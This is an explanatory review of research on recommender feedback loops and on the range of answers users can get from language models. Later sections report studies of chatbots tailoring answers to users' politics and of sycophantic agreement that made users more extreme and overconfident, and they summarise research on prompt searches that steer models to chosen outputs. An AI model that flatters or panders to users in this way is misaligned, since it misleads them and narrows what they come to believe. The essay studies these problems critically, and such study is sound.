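Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that users also tire quickly of very similar recommendations. This is negative feedback, because exposure lowers the appeal of more exposure. A crude way to model boredom is to subtract the step that biased assimilation adds. Ten cooking shows would then lower Noor's affinity for them from 0.60 to 0.25, instead of raising it to 0.89. Under this rule, a service could not hold her to one kind of programme by repeating it, since repetition would make everything else more attractive.

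Biased assimilation can lead to moderate opinions if it is weak enough. In *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012), an opinion is a number between 0 and 1, and a separate number measures how biased the person is. When a strongly biased person keeps hearing the same mix of views, their opinion goes to 0 or 1, depending on which side of a threshold it started, and more of the same mix can never carry it across. A weakly biased person who hears the same mix drifts to the threshold instead.

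In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) model a user's interest in each item as a separate number with no upper or lower limit, rather than as a share of a fixed budget. A higher number makes a click more likely. If a click raises interest and ignoring the item lowers it, interest can keep rising or keep falling without limit. They call interest strongly degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from its starting value and stays away. They proved that this happens when each change is limited in size and the average change stays clearly positive at high interest and clearly negative at low interest.

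They then simulated a service that shows five items at a time. Under every selection rule except random choice, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that exposure reinforced most. Unlike Noor, this user can't undo a change by watching something else, because interest in one item doesn't affect interest in another. Jiang and colleagues suggest limiting how often a service shows each item. This limit requires a catalogue that keeps growing.

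Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every simulated item goes to an extreme, but their settings contradict this. They drew each item's step at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so about half were negative. For those items a click lowers interest, pulling it back towards zero, much as boredom would.

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) models a recommender that learns from a user whose preferences are also changing. When the recommender gives an item a positive score, the user is slightly more likely to enjoy it than the recommender predicts, and when the score is negative, slightly less likely. This drift is strongest for moderate scores and fades once the user has a firm opinion. The recommender learns from the exaggerated reactions and makes its scores more extreme, which shifts the user's next reactions further.

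A user vector stays fixed only if it is zero, and any other vector grows longer at every step. When the items' features are uncorrelated, every nonzero score moves further from zero and keeps its sign. Simulated users therefore ended up almost certain to like some items and dislike the rest. A user with a taste for a rare type of item still saw it more and more often, even when it made up only 0.1% of the catalogue, because similar but more common items led them to it.

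Carroll and colleagues instead proposed learning how preferences change from records of what people saw and chose. Their method assumes a known link between preferences and choices, then trains a neural network to infer the changes. They tested it on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove most of these users to the same small region of possible preferences. It scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for one that optimised only for the next choice. But when they scored the same choices by the users' original preferences, the long-term recommender got −0.08 and the other got 1.99.

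Carroll and colleagues then added penalties for moving people away from their original preferences or from the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. With these penalties, the long-term recommender's engagement fell to 5.28, but its score under the original preferences rose to 6.21. They had deliberately made some preferences easier to satisfy than others, which gave the recommender an incentive to push people towards them, and they note that real settings may lack this incentive. The method does not predict in general whether a person's range shrinks. With enough varied data, it could estimate what a new recommender would do before a company releases it, though researchers cannot observe real users' true preferences to check the estimate.

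### Field experiments on video and social feeds

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week test on Facebook's video recommendations, with 37,000 users in each group. In one group, the service cut the scores of videos with borderline nudity to a tenth for users who had been seeing many of them. These users saw fewer such videos over time, and the group's likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The test measured exposure and engagement, so it can't show whether anyone's taste had drifted. If anything, the rise in engagement suggests that many users had not come to want the videos the service kept showing them.

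In automated audits, programs that blindly follow recommendations often reach increasingly partisan or false material. But Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West note in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* that, in studies of real users' browsing, people mostly reach such material by other routes, such as links from other websites. The audit programs behave like the person in Dean and Morgenstern's model, who never turns an item down.

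Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide the main randomised evidence on video in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they altered YouTube recommendations to create the narrow feeds and "rabbit holes" that critics describe. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants used a custom-built video site for an average of 23 minutes, then answered questions about their views. The altered recommendations had little effect on political opinions.

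A step size of 0.1 would have produced a large shift within ten videos, so this result is strong evidence against fast drift in political attitudes. It is much weaker evidence about slow drift, because with a step size of 0.001, ten exposures would raise an affinity of 0.60 only to 0.604, a change far too small for a survey to detect. A thousand exposures, however, would raise it to 0.90.

Experiments on social feeds have lasted longer. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. Replacing the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first, changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms. It had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Biased assimilation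 predicts opposite shifts on the left and right, which could cancel out in average attitudes but should have appeared as a change in polarisation.

Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X in 2023 without the company's involvement. They randomly assigned US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the experiment could test the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

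| Share of users who | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had an unfavourable view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

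Switching the algorithm on moved a combined measure of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), but switching it off had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed party loyalty or affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties.

Exposure therefore changed opinions, but the pattern fits biased assimilation poorly. Under that rule, people on opposite sides should move apart, whereas the average user moved towards the conservative content that X's algorithm promoted. The shift on the Trump investigations fits partly, because it seems to have been concentrated among his more loyal supporters. Affective polarisation stayed stable, but it measures feelings about parties, so opinions on particular issues could still have spread further apart.

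Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after returning to the chronological feed. If this explanation is right, part of the lasting effect comes from the platform's stored list of followed accounts, which none of the models above includes. Users had originally chosen their own feeds, so those who switched the algorithm on may also differ from those who switched it off.

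Gauthier and colleagues also mention an independent experiment that kept X's algorithm but used a browser extension to reorder posts. Moving posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down the feed did change affective polarisation.

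## Which answers a user can draw out of a language model

Mia could reach only the films on a list of four, but a language model has no list to pick from. It builds each reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a reply of only ten tokens could take about 10^47 forms. There are too many possible replies to count, and counting them would be mostly pointless because thousands would make the same case for the tram in slightly different words. An answer range therefore has to count positions and claims, so somebody must first decide which sentences express the same one.

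### What any prompt at all could produce

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) ask whether a person who could choose any prompt could bring a model to any state. They define a meaning as a group of sentences that an outside judge treats as equivalent, and argue that a well-trained model can reach any meaning "albeit with small probability". In its basic form, a language model picks tokens with the same softmax rule as the recommenders above, so every token, and therefore every sentence, has some chance of appearing. But if each of ten tokens has a 1% chance, the whole sentence has a chance of one in 10^20. Soatto and colleagues also derive conditions under which the right prompt makes a chosen meaning almost certain. Their concern is misuse, and they add that a designer can adjust the sampling to keep the model out of unwanted states.

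Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, tested a smaller version of the question. They took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and used search algorithms to look for up to ten tokens that, placed before a passage, would make a chosen target the model's most likely next token. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. The search succeeded over 97% of the time when the target was the actual next token in the article, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens the model already ranked as most likely. For Falcon-7b, the success rate fell to 46% when they drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, although adding four or fewer tokens was sometimes enough to turn one of the least likely tokens into the most likely.

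These results cover single tokens and are only lower bounds. Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit for self-attention, the component of a language model that passes information between tokens. If the existing text pushes this component's output too far from the target, no prompt of a given length can correct it. The limit loosens as the prompt gets longer.

A user can get a current assistant to produce a specific sentence without using a search algorithm. If Ben types "Repeat after me: trams cause traffic jams", the assistant will usually repeat the sentence. For this reason, the answer range includes only answers to messages that a user could plausibly send.

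### A dialogue as a control process

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) randomly samples the messages a user might send instead of searching for a perfect prompt. It describes a dialogue in the terms engineers use for a machine with controls.

| Part | What it is | In Ben's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| State | The opening text, and after that the model's latest reply | The assistant's current answer about trams |
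| Input | Whatever the user can change at each turn | Ben's next message |
| Dynamics | The rule that turns the dialogue so far into the next reply | The language model |
| Readout | A function that turns a reply into a measurement | A score from 0 (against the tram) to 1 (in favour) |

The reachable set here is the set of readout values a user can get from a given opening in a given number of turns. A set of values is controllable if the user can reach all of them from every opening. Suppose Ben's answer range, which is his reachable set, runs from 0.1 to 0.9 after a neutral opening but only from 0.1 to 0.5 after he mentions that he campaigns against the tram. Only the values from 0.1 to 0.5 are controllable across these two openings.

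A score can take any value between 0 and 1, but each score comes from a separate piece of text, so a user might get 0.32 and 0.34 but never 0.33. Cheng and colleagues therefore divide the scale into bins and ask which bins a user can reach. For readouts that are already categories, such as "toxic" and "non-toxic", each category is a bin.

### How many dialogues to sample

An auditor draws messages at random from some assumed distribution, runs a dialogue with them and records the bin of the final answer. The auditor also chooses a threshold p and ignores any bin that comes up with a lower probability than that. If N is the number of bins and δ is the accepted risk of missing something, the number of dialogues m must be at least N and satisfy

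m ≥ log(δ ÷ N) ÷ log(1 − p).

Suppose the auditor divides opinions on the tram into 20 bins and wants 95% confidence of seeing every bin that has a probability of at least 5%. One dialogue misses such a bin with a probability of at most 0.95, so m independent dialogues all miss it with a probability of at most 0.95^m. The chance of missing at least one such bin is then at most 20 × 0.95^m. This is 0.05 or less when 0.95^m is at most 0.0025, which takes 117 dialogues.

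The calculation assumes nothing about how the model works, so an outsider can use it on a commercial assistant. Adding bins requires few extra dialogues. For 100 bins, the formula gives 149 dialogues, but 117 are enough because at most 20 bins can each have a probability of at least 5%. Looking for rarer answers requires many more dialogues. With 20 bins, a threshold of 1% requires 597 and a threshold of 0.1% requires 5,989. In a check on one model, using ten bins, Cheng and colleagues found that about 40 dialogues were enough, while the formula gave 104.

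Cheng and colleagues' proof shows only that a target missing from the sample comes up in fewer than 5% of dialogues, although they write that it is unreachable with 95% confidence. A target that comes up in 1% of dialogues would be missing from 31% of audits of this size.

All these probabilities depend on which messages the auditor samples. Suppose an assistant gives a balanced summary to anyone who asks a plain question about the tram, and argues for the tram when asked to. If one in ten sampled messages is a request for that argument, an audit of 117 dialogues will almost certainly find it. If one in 200 is, the audit will miss it 56% of the time, even though the assistant is the same. Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees don't carry over to a different distribution of inputs, a different readout or different openings. An auditor measuring Ben's answer range therefore needs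 evidence about what real users ask.

Estimating the controllable set takes many more dialogues, because the auditor must repeat the sampling from many openings. Cheng and colleagues look for bins that users can reach from at least 90% of openings. With 20 bins and their other settings, the formulas require roughly 60 openings and 220 dialogues from each, or about 13,000 dialogues in total.

Their procedure keeps only the bins reached from every sampled opening. They state that this can't leave out a bin that belongs in the set, but their own example shows that it can. The example has four openings and four text lengths, and each length is reachable from exactly three of the openings. If the requirement is 75% of openings, all four lengths qualify, but the procedure would discard them all. The result can therefore be low because some bins can't be reached from a few openings, even if users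 can reach most bins from nearly every opening.

### What the experiments measured

Cheng and colleagues tested three small language models on tasks where the output was simple to measure. In the main task, a simulated user asked for a text with a certain level of formality, from 0 to 1, and a separate program scored the result. If the score was off, the user reported the error and asked again, for up to five turns. Another model wrote the conversation openings. The table shows how much of each range was controllable when the first message included five worked examples.

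| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | under 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Text of 1 to 10 characters | under 80% | under 80% | 80% |
| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An even or an odd number | under 100% | 100% | under 100% |

Success on one task didn't predict success on another. Qwen3-4B covered the whole range of formality but almost none of the range of word lengths. On the word-length task, it often produced stock sentences such as "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog."

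Without the example sentences at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% formality, no model covered the full range in five turns. In the dialogues with examples that Cheng and colleagues looked at closely, Qwen3-4B mostly copied the nearest example and changed a few words, so the user had in effect supplied the range. Ben would be doing something similar if he pasted in five paragraphs with different views on the tram and asked for another like the third.

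In tests of Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), larger models covered more of the formality range. When given no examples, even the largest missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. The assistants most people use are far larger, so these figures are probably a poor guide to what their users can reach.

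An image generator can produce a full range of outputs without letting users control which one they get. When Cheng and colleagues asked for images with a given colour saturation, two of the generators produced every level on the scale, but the correlation between the level requested and the level received was below 0.1. Similarly, an assistant that took a random position on the tram each time would have a complete answer range, but Ben could not choose which answer he got. An audit should therefore also report how well the answers match the requests, as Cheng and colleagues do for their tasks.

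*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) extends this approach from the dialogue to the inside of the model. It describes a language model as four nested processes, in which information moves between the tokens of a text, through the model's layers, from one generated token to the next, and between the model and the outside world. GenCtrl's dialogues belong to the last process, which the paper calls the interaction axis. The paper proposes adding a feedback controller that monitors the model as it runs and corrects it without retraining.

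In GenCtrl's experiments, the person typing the messages controls the model, whereas Amo Alonso and Pavone want AI that reliably shows specified behaviour and avoids other behaviour, which gives control to whoever writes the specification. A company that used such a controller to keep answers on political topics within set limits would make its assistant more controllable in their sense, but would shrink its users' answer range.

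### Reading a position from an answer

None of GenCtrl's tasks involved opinions. To use the method on political or moral topics, an auditor would need a way to identify the position an answer takes, which is much harder than counting letters.

An answer can present a position without endorsing it. "Opponents say that trams take road space from buses" gives Ben the opponents' claim, so it belongs in his answer range, but it may affect him differently from an answer that argues the point outright. A readout should record separately which positions an answer contains and which it supports. A single scale from 0 to 1 also hides other differences. A summary that makes a strong case for each side, a refusal to discuss the topic and a vague reply with no arguments could all score about 0.5, though only the summary gives Ben the arguments for both sides.

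Some common tools for comparing texts can rate a statement and its denial as very similar. A sentence embedding is a vector that a program computes from a sentence, such that sentences with similar content get similar vectors. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) used sentence embeddings to compare "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" with "Claude Shannon is not the father of information theory". The similarity was 0.94, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Changing "information theory" to "quantum theory" instead gave a lower similarity, 0.805. A readout built on such similarities could put an argument for the tram and its denial in the same bin.

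Small errors also matter more here than in an ordinary average, because a single answer is enough to mark a bin as reached. If the readout misjudges 2% of answers, there is a 91% chance that an audit of 117 dialogues contains at least one mistake, and each mistake can add a position that the assistant never expressed. Requiring several answers in a bin before counting it, or having people check every answer in the rarely used bins, would reduce these errors. Human annotators can also disagree, and Soatto and colleagues point out that two of them can give the same sentence contrary meanings. If all the annotators oppose the tram, a moderate defence of it may look extreme to them, so the labels should come from people with a range of views.

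Covering several topics at once quickly increases the number of dialogues needed. Three topics with 20 bins each have 8,000 combinations, and if all of them were equally likely, finding every one with 95% confidence would take about 96,000 dialogues. Opinions on different topics often go together, so the real number of combinations may be much smaller. Cheng and colleagues recommend coarser bins when the number becomes unmanageable.

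### How varied the answers are by default

Wright and colleagues counted distinct claims, which avoided the need for a scale of positions. They tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, released between late 2022 and August 2025. The 155 topics included general ones, such as nuclear weapons and feminism, and people and events from 12 countries. For every topic, each model answered the same 200 prompts, adapted from human-written requests such as "write me an essay about" a topic. A language model split the 1.7 million responses into about 70 million claims, and another program grouped two claims together if each implied the other.

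To measure diversity, they used a formula from ecology:

diversity = exp(−the sum of p × log p over all groups of claims),

where p is a group's share of all the claims. Four equally common claims give a diversity of 4. If one of the four makes up 70% of the total and the others 10% each, the diversity is only 2.6. The result is the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied.

Samples of equal size would understate the difference in variety between a repetitive source and a more varied one, because the sample from the varied source would miss more rare claims. Wright and colleagues therefore used the number of claims that appeared only once or twice to estimate how completely each sample represented its source. They then cut the samples down to the same level of completeness.

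Every model was less varied than the top 40 Google results for the same topics. The search results had an average diversity of 3,110, which is 18.7% higher than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. The true gap is probably larger, because the search samples were often less complete than those from the models. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but by these figures it was 15.7% less varied.

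Answers have become more diverse over time in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5's answers were more than five times as varied as those of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old, so the gap between models and search may have changed.

Retrieval, in which a program finds relevant passages on the web and adds them to the prompt before the model answers, also increased diversity. Average diversity was about 940 without retrieval, and retrieval added about 660. The gain was largest for topics with varied search results, including topics about the United States, where the team ran its searches. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same standard claims.

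The team could compare eight countries. For topics from five of them, the models' claims matched the English Wikipedia significantly more than the Wikipedia in the local language. For the other three, the difference was not significant. All the prompts were in English, so people who ask in the local language might get different claims.

These figures describe what a large group of people would see between them. Few individual users send 200 differently worded prompts about one topic or read 40 web pages about it. The method also counts false claims the same as true ones, so some of the extra variety in the search results could be errors. It slightly overstates diversity in general, because about 14% of the claims that the program left ungrouped belonged in an existing group.

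### Fewer claims or fewer positions

An assistant that makes few different claims can still offer more positions than one that makes many. An assistant that drew on 1,000 equally common arguments for the tram and none against it would have a diversity of 1,000. Another that always gave the same two arguments, one for the tram and one against, would have a diversity of 2 but would offer Ben both positions. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, report a case like the first, in which models wrote only positive reviews of books that had a mixed reception. Such reviews could make many different points and still all take the same side.

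A model's default answers may also be a small part of what it can write. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) call the variety in ordinary use accessible diversity. They call the variety that appears when a model is repeatedly asked for a new answer, with all earlier ones ruled out, latent diversity. They tested ten models with prompts such as "Write a short story about a well-known chemist". In ten tries at the same prompt, models named between 1.9 and 4 different people on average. When asked to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, models kept giving Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know of at least 200. In the most extreme case, accessible diversity was 1% of latent diversity.

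Asking for another example in a follow-up message worked about as well as the systematic probing over the same number of answers. Asking for several examples at once also helped every model tested, but making the models' choice of words more random did little. When pushed for more answers, some models began to give invalid names. For Qwen 2.5, an older model, 71% of the names were invalid. Even with probing, the models left out most of the people they could have named.

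The pattern for famous chemists may not hold for contested topics, since asking for another chemist takes no special knowledge and asking for another political view might. If it does hold, the default answers would be a poor guide to the range of answers a model can give, and what users see would depend heavily on whether they ask for alternatives. Wright and colleagues' prompts named a topic without taking a side, so their results show what people get when they don't ask for a particular view, but not whether someone who wanted the opposing case could get it.

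The number of distinct claims could still affect which beliefs a user can reach, because people change their minds in response to particular reasons. Ben might ask for arguments for the tram, get the same three every time and find none convincing. A fourth, which a web search would have turned up, might have changed his mind.

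## How questions, memory and agreement shape the answers users see

If Ben asks an assistant why trams fail, he will mostly read about failing trams, although the assistant would argue that trams succeed if he asked it to. The answers he sees depend on how he words his questions, what the assistant knows about him and how readily it agrees with him. Each of these can make some answers unlikely to appear, even though the assistant could still give them.

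### How beliefs affect the question

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants on Google, ChatGPT and their own search tools. The narrow search effect occurs when people word a search in a way that reflects what they already think, and a tool designed to return the most relevant material gives them results that fit.

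To measure the first step, they asked 768 people what they believed about six topics and what search term they would use to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. Between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned to one side, depending on the topic, and people's terms tended to lean the same way as their beliefs. The link was weak, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.24, so beliefs explained at most 6% of the variation in wording. When people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation rose to 0.34. Only 8% of that group said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, so most of the slant was probably unintentional.

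For the second step, the researchers randomly assigned participants opposite search terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Some participants searched Google, while others read an answer from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The last two columns show the difference in belief between participants assigned opposite terms.

| Topic | Correlation of belief and wording | Gap after Google | Gap after ChatGPT |
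|---|---|---|---|
| Future gas prices | 0.23 | 0.54 SD | 0.53 SD |
| Future crime rates | 0.13 | 0.29 SD | 0.53 SD |
| Nuclear energy | 0.19 | 1.39 SD | 0.50 SD |

ChatGPT's answers acknowledged the opposing view, but a gap remained. These figures compare people who read opposite answers, so the shift would probably be smaller for someone who would otherwise have read a balanced answer.

The two steps together have a much smaller effect. In a study of caffeine and health with 751 people, about half searched with their own terms and the rest with "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those who used their own terms, a one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards, and only 0.045 of this came through the wording of the search. Among those who used the balanced term, it predicted a 0.55-point difference, so people kept most of their earlier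 belief either way. Subtracting the two figures gives a gap of 0.09, but the paper's direct test of the difference gives 0.14.

Users who ask a one-sided question can still reach other answers by typing the opposite question, but they may not do so unprompted. In a small study of 130 people, those who ran a second search held on to their initial beliefs just as strongly as those who ran only one. Asking people before they searched how the opposite term might change their view helped more. It cut the gap in views between people who ran opposite searches about caffeine from 1.67 points to 0.87 on a seven-point scale.

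### Chat compared with web search

An early experiment suggests that people ask more one-sided questions in a chat than in a search box. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had 115 people research a contested US policy, such as universal health care, with either a web search tool or a GPT-4 chat tool. Both tools drew on the same 47 documents for each topic. For each person, the researchers subtracted the percentage of queries that went against the person's existing view from the percentage that favoured it. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points for web search, 15.0 for chat and 16.2 for chat with links to sources. People made about 3.5 queries each, so the chat figures amount to a difference of roughly half a query per person.

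Attitudes changed no more with chat than with web search. But afterwards, chat users showed a stronger preference for a new article that matched their view over one that opposed it. Their agreement ratings for the two articles differed by 1.8 to 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 for web search users.

In a second experiment, Sharma, Liao and Xiao recruited 148 more people and slanted the chat tool towards or against each person's view. The measure of one-sided questions was 43% with a supportive tool, 16% with a neutral one and 12% with an opposing one. Agreement from the tool encouraged people to ask more one-sided questions, but disagreement did little to make their questions more balanced. Slanted questions and slanted answers could therefore reinforce each other.

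The first experiment also shows that an unlikely answer can still be within reach. Only about 5% of queries sought the side the person opposed. If every query had a 5% chance of doing so, someone who sent three would have a 14% chance of asking for the opposing case at least once, and someone who sent 50 would have a 92% chance. But people vary, and some would never ask. For them, the opposing case is outside the answer range unless the assistant brings it up unasked.

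### Answering more than the user asked

An assistant can offset a slanted question by giving a broader answer. Leung and Urminsky tested this with 793 people, who each wrote a query about how ageing affects mental ability. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to make its answer as relevant and accurate as possible for half of them, and to cover pros, cons and several perspectives for the other half. Both answers were about 250 words long. People who read the broad answer ended up with a more positive view of ageing than the other group, by 0.58 points (about 0.4 SD), and found the answer just as useful and relevant.

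This is good evidence that a broad-answer setting can change beliefs without annoying users. It compares two groups after they read their answers, so it doesn't show how much any individual's beliefs changed. Many people don't have firm opinions about ageing or caffeine, and Leung and Urminsky expect smaller effects on politically polarised topics. They add that broad answers don't help someone who wants the Eiffel Tower's opening hours, and can expose people to misinformation on topics that attract a lot of it.

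Some products already broaden queries automatically. Microsoft's AI version of Bing changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons" before searching, but it did not do this consistently, and the narrow search effect for caffeine still appeared. A researcher on an MIT study of chatbots' answers about elections suggested that an assistant could instead start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation shape what follows (Fortune, 2025). Wording still matters with newer models. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that people approved of AI answers to politically charged questions less often than answers to neutral questions on the same issue.

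Users might also choose broader answers themselves. In a survey of 101 people by Leung and Urminsky, 84% were interested in a "Search Broadly" button, though this is weak evidence that they would use it.

### Different answers for different partisans

Two people can ask the same question and get different answers if the assistant has clues about their politics. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) audited ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and xAI's Grok with simulated users. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played 15 characters, combining five political identities with three conversational tones. Each character tried to persuade the chatbot on immigration, election integrity and vaccines, then asked the same factual questions as the others. The researchers repeated every set-up 100 times.

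*AI Pandering* reports in its abstract that the chatbots converged towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60–90% of conversations. This figure needs careful interpretation because the simulated user decided when it had won the argument, and many of the positions were ones a reasonable person could accept, such as voter ID being a sensible safeguard. The simulated users also stated their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do, so Bisbee and colleagues treat their estimates as a ceiling. They also used embeddings to compare the chatbot's text with the user's, but the similarity rose by only 0.0016 per turn, and embeddings are an unreliable measure of agreement.

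The factual questions are easier to interpret. When asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 US election, ChatGPT gave a flat "no" to about 60–70% of the most conservative characters, compared with over 85% of centrists and liberals. Grok did so for about 65% of the most conservative characters and 75% of liberals. The remaining answers typically hedged, for example by mentioning people's concerns before adding that investigations had found no evidence. On whether vaccines do more harm than good, both chatbots said "no" in over 90% of answers overall, with almost no difference by politics. ChatGPT's account of the main cause of global warming did not vary with politics, and Grok's varied only slightly.

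Recommendations varied more. Grok suggested Fox News to a wider range of characters than ChatGPT did, although in conversation it was, if anything, less likely than ChatGPT to agree with conservative positions. When Grok recommended the left-wing author Naomi Klein, 98% of the time it was to the most left-wing character. A conservative could still have asked for left-wing authors by name, but someone who relies on open-ended recommendations might never learn those names.

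### Newer models take different approaches

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six more recent models. The simulated user revealed a political view over seven messages, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The table gives the results for abortion on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The last column shows the lowest and highest average positions across groups of users, counting only answers that took a position.

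| Model | Answers that took a position | Average position, by group of users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | – |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | – |

GPT-5.5 gave strongly liberal users firmly pro-choice answers and strongly conservative users a compromise. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but in only 3% of its answers to everyone else. The figures for every model except GPT-5.5 are much less certain because those models took so few positions to average.

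Timoneda counts a summary of both sides as a refusal if the assistant endorses neither, so the low percentages in the table don't mean that users found little to read.

All six models shifted towards the user's opinion on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so an inability to adapt doesn't explain their restraint on abortion. On climate change, four of them gave nearly the same answer to everyone, but Gemma took a position with sceptics only about half the time, and Grok's score for agreement with the scientific consensus fell from 9.6 out of 10 when it knew nothing about the user to 6.8 with strong sceptics. All six condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it and kept pressing.

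The audit comes closest to showing that users could not reach a position when it compares two versions of Grok. In February 2026, Grok 3 averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users when it took a position on abortion. By July, after an update, Grok 4.3 averaged below 5 with the same script and almost never gave a liberal answer, whatever users revealed about themselves. But the script did not include a request for the strongest pro-choice argument, which Grok might well have written. None of these audits tested whether users could get the other side by asking for it.

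Some evidence also suggests that assistants do not simply mirror users' views. Hvylya reports that the Financial Times compared chatbots' answers with tens of thousands of people's responses to policy questions and concluded that every major chatbot nudges users towards moderate views. Grok pulled towards the centre-right, and the others it tested pulled towards the centre-left. An assistant can nudge users this way and still adapt its answers to them, as GPT-5.5 did when it offered conservatives a compromise instead of agreeing with them.

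### When the assistant remembers

In these audits, the assistant's information about the user came from a single conversation, so a new conversation would start without it. A memory feature carries information from one conversation to the next. If Ben once mentioned that he campaigns against the tram, that could affect the answer to a neutral question he asks weeks later.

There is little evidence on how memory changes answers to contested questions. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a test that used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, a setting where users describe themselves or say how they want it to respond. The researchers entered statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked eight questions on unrelated topics. ChatGPT's answers varied with the user's inferred politics, and one set of recommendations included going to church. When ChatGPT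 had no information about the user, its answers were most similar to those for left-leaning users, so personalisation probably changes answers more for conservatives.

Remembering a user's politics makes some answers less likely but doesn't necessarily remove them, because the user can still ask for the opposing case. But the user may not know there is anything to correct. Although Ben can see that his own question was slanted, he has no way to compare his answer with the one his neighbour got.

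### Agreement

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. It arises partly because developers train models to produce answers that people rate highly, and raters tend to favour agreement. Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, found that five early chatbots agreed with users' opinions about three times as often as they disagreed.

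Newer models also favor the user's stated view. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini on three sets of two-choice questions in which the user had already stated a view. Without special instructions, the model agreed with the user 72–80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. On one set, an instruction to put accuracy before agreement reduced the rate from 72% to 55%.

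Sycophancy can also make people surer of what they already think. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people and found that political conversations with sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). PsyPost quotes their warning about people's "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI".

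Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal conflicts rather than politics. Eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people more convinced they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. If sycophancy affects political beliefs in the same way, it could narrow the range of beliefs users can reach by making them less willing to reconsider, even when opposing arguments remain available.

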